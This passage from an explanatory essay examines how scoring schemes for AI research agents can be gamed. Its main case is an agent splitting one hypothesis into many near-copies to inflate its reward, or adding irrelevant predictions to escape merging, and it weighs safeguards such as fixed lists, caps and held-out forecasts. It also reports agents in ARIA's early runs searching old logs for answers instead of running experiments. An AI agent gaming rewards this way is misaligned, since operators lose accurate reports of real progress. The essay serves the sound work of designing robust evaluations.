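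Suppose a patient is constantly thirsty and urinates a lot. The cause could be type 1 or type 2 diabetes, or diabetes insipidus, an unrelated disorder in which the body fails to retain water but blood sugar is normal. A normal blood sugar reading rules out type 1 and type 2 together, so listing them separately shouldn't earn an agent more for this test. Himsworth's test distinguishes type 1 from type 2, so an agent that proposed it should earn a reward for the distinction.

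The same split therefore inflates the reward for one test but justifies a reward for another. The scorer needs to check whether the variants predict different results for the test the agent ran, and whether the operator cares about the difference, but it doesn't need to guess why the agent split the hypothesis.

### How the safeguards fail

An operator can reduce the gain from splitting by scoring hypotheses by class, discounting similar ones, or rewarding only what earlier findings had not revealed. The operator can also restrict how the agent writes its list of rivals, or base rewards on something other than which rivals survive testing.

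Fixing the list before the experiment stops the agent from adding variants once it knows the result. But in the yeast example, the agent splits B before it adds the nutrient, so this rule wouldn't prevent the inflation. Someone else has to write the list or check it for variants.

If someone else writes an agent's list of hypotheses, the list may leave out the correct one. *LLM-AutoSciLab* compares its method with one that chooses experiments in much the same way but draws its hypotheses from a fixed library. On easy problems about enzyme reactions, the library method found the correct law in 78% of cases and LLM-AutoSciLab in 56%. On the hard problems, which included mechanisms outside the standard textbook library, the library method found none and LLM-AutoSciLab found 43%. The methods differ in other ways too, but a fixed library works best when it includes the correct law.

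Himsworth would have earned no reward for distinguishing two types of diabetes if the list had contained only "diabetes". The operator could allow additions between experiments and count them only from the next test. That would reward a new distinction when someone tests it, but it would also let the agent split a rival before each test.

Du and Chung evaluated Station against a fixed list. Before the runs, they divided the main findings of three published papers into 10 to 12 parts each. The agents, who had no access to the papers, recovered an average of 62.7% of the parts. They could not influence the list and so could not inflate the score, but it still depends on how the researchers divided the findings. In the planning task, for instance, Station recovered more of the findings about what a network represents than of those about how it plans, so dividing the first group more finely would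 have raised its score.

Having a separate party write the rivals works only if that party has the right incentive. A second model that earns a fixed amount per rival can earn more by splitting hypotheses. If it instead earns a reward when the first agent's favourite fails, adding copies of a rival doesn't help, because they don't make the favourite more likely to fail. This scheme could also reward the discovery that diabetes is two diseases. If the favourite is "diabetes is a single disease", the two-disease rival is useful because Himsworth's test might refute the favourite.

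The second model may still omit the same hypotheses as the first, especially if the two have similar training. The results of Terwiesch and colleagues suggest using models from different developers, although ideas for student products are only a rough guide to scientific hypotheses.

A cap on the number of rivals limits the inflation but doesn't remove the incentive. Suppose the agent may list four rivals and plans a test that can refute only B. If the test refutes B, the agent earns 1 point for a list of four different rivals that includes B, but 4 points for a list of four copies of B. Under a cap, each copy also takes the place of a serious rival. A cap could exclude legitimate variants too, leaving room for two types of diabetes but perhaps not for the rarer inherited forms.

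A low cap may at least not reduce accuracy much. EpiCompass varied how many candidates the model wrote each time it proposed a hypothesis. On the enzyme problems, accuracy rose from 74.1% with one or two candidates to 79.0% with four, and hardly changed between four and sixteen. Repetition could explain why the extra candidates didn't help, but EpiCompass didn't measure it. The system also keeps earlier hypotheses, so the experiment didn't cap the whole list.

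An operator could instead merge hypotheses that make the same predictions on a fixed set of tests. This handles paraphrases well, but an agent can avoid the merge by giving each variant an irrelevant extra prediction. For example, "a contaminant is poisoning the yeast" can become "a contaminant is poisoning the yeast, and the medium will turn cloudy when cooled". With ten yes/no tests in the set, the agent can turn one hypothesis into 1,024 variants, each with a different combination of predictions.

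Merging all hypotheses that predict the same result in the test at hand would prevent this, but the count could then no longer be used to tell a good test from one that refutes a strawman. The seventeen yeast hypotheses would become two groups, and the nutrient test would eliminate one. Every other error-free yes/no test on which the hypotheses disagree would also eliminate exactly one group. To rank the tests, the scorer would have to weight the groups by probability, which would again require a conserved prior.

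The choice of tests also determines whether the scorer keeps a legitimate split. If the only tests are blood sugar measurements at diagnosis, the two types of diabetes may look the same, and the scorer would merge them. Including the response to insulin keeps the types separate.

The opposite mistake is to reward a distinction that no permitted experiment can make. Shetty and Braga-Neto found this mistake in DiscoverPhysics, a benchmark that grades an agent's predictions and its explanation. In two of its simulated worlds, the top explanation grade depended on such a distinction. All 15 attempts that predicted the motion accurately in those worlds failed the explanation grade, compared with 5 of 9 accurate attempts in worlds where experiments could identify the answer. Shetty and Braga-Neto's program can warn an operator about such cases. For one model of how a drug moves through the body,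 it showed that no experiment using only oral doses could determine all the parameters, and it recommended adding an intravenous dose.

Rewarding an agent for its predictions on held-out data avoids counting rivals. The scorer hides some experimental results, and the agent's reward is higher if it gave those results a high probability. Sixteen copies of B that divide B's probability among them produce the same forecast as B alone, so splitting adds no reward.

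But splitting can raise the agent's reward again if the scorer rewards improvement in the forecast. Suppose the secret result is that another flask of the same yeast resumes growth after someone adds the nutrient. If the agent starts with A and B at 1/2 each, its own nutrient test improves its forecast by 1 bit. If it starts with a uniform prior over A and sixteen contaminants, the same test appears to improve the forecast by 4.09 bits. The scorer can avoid this by scoring only the final forecast, or by measuring improvement from a starting forecast that the agent doesn't control.

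Good predictions also don't guarantee a correct explanation. *LLM-AutoSciLab* reports that on a benchmark of simulated physical laws, equations found by PySR, a program that searches for equations to fit data, predicted held-out results almost perfectly in 75% of cases but had the right form in only 24%. An operator who wants to know the mechanism would therefore need to choose held-out experiments in conditions where wrong equations predict poorly. For diabetes, the held-out data would have to include patients' responses to insulin, because distinguishing the types might not much improve a forecast of blood sugar at diagnosis.

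The held-out results also have to stay secret. In ARIA's early runs, some agents could see logs from previous attempts and sometimes searched them for the rules instead of running new experiments. ARIA then isolated the runs from one another and restricted what the agents could remember.
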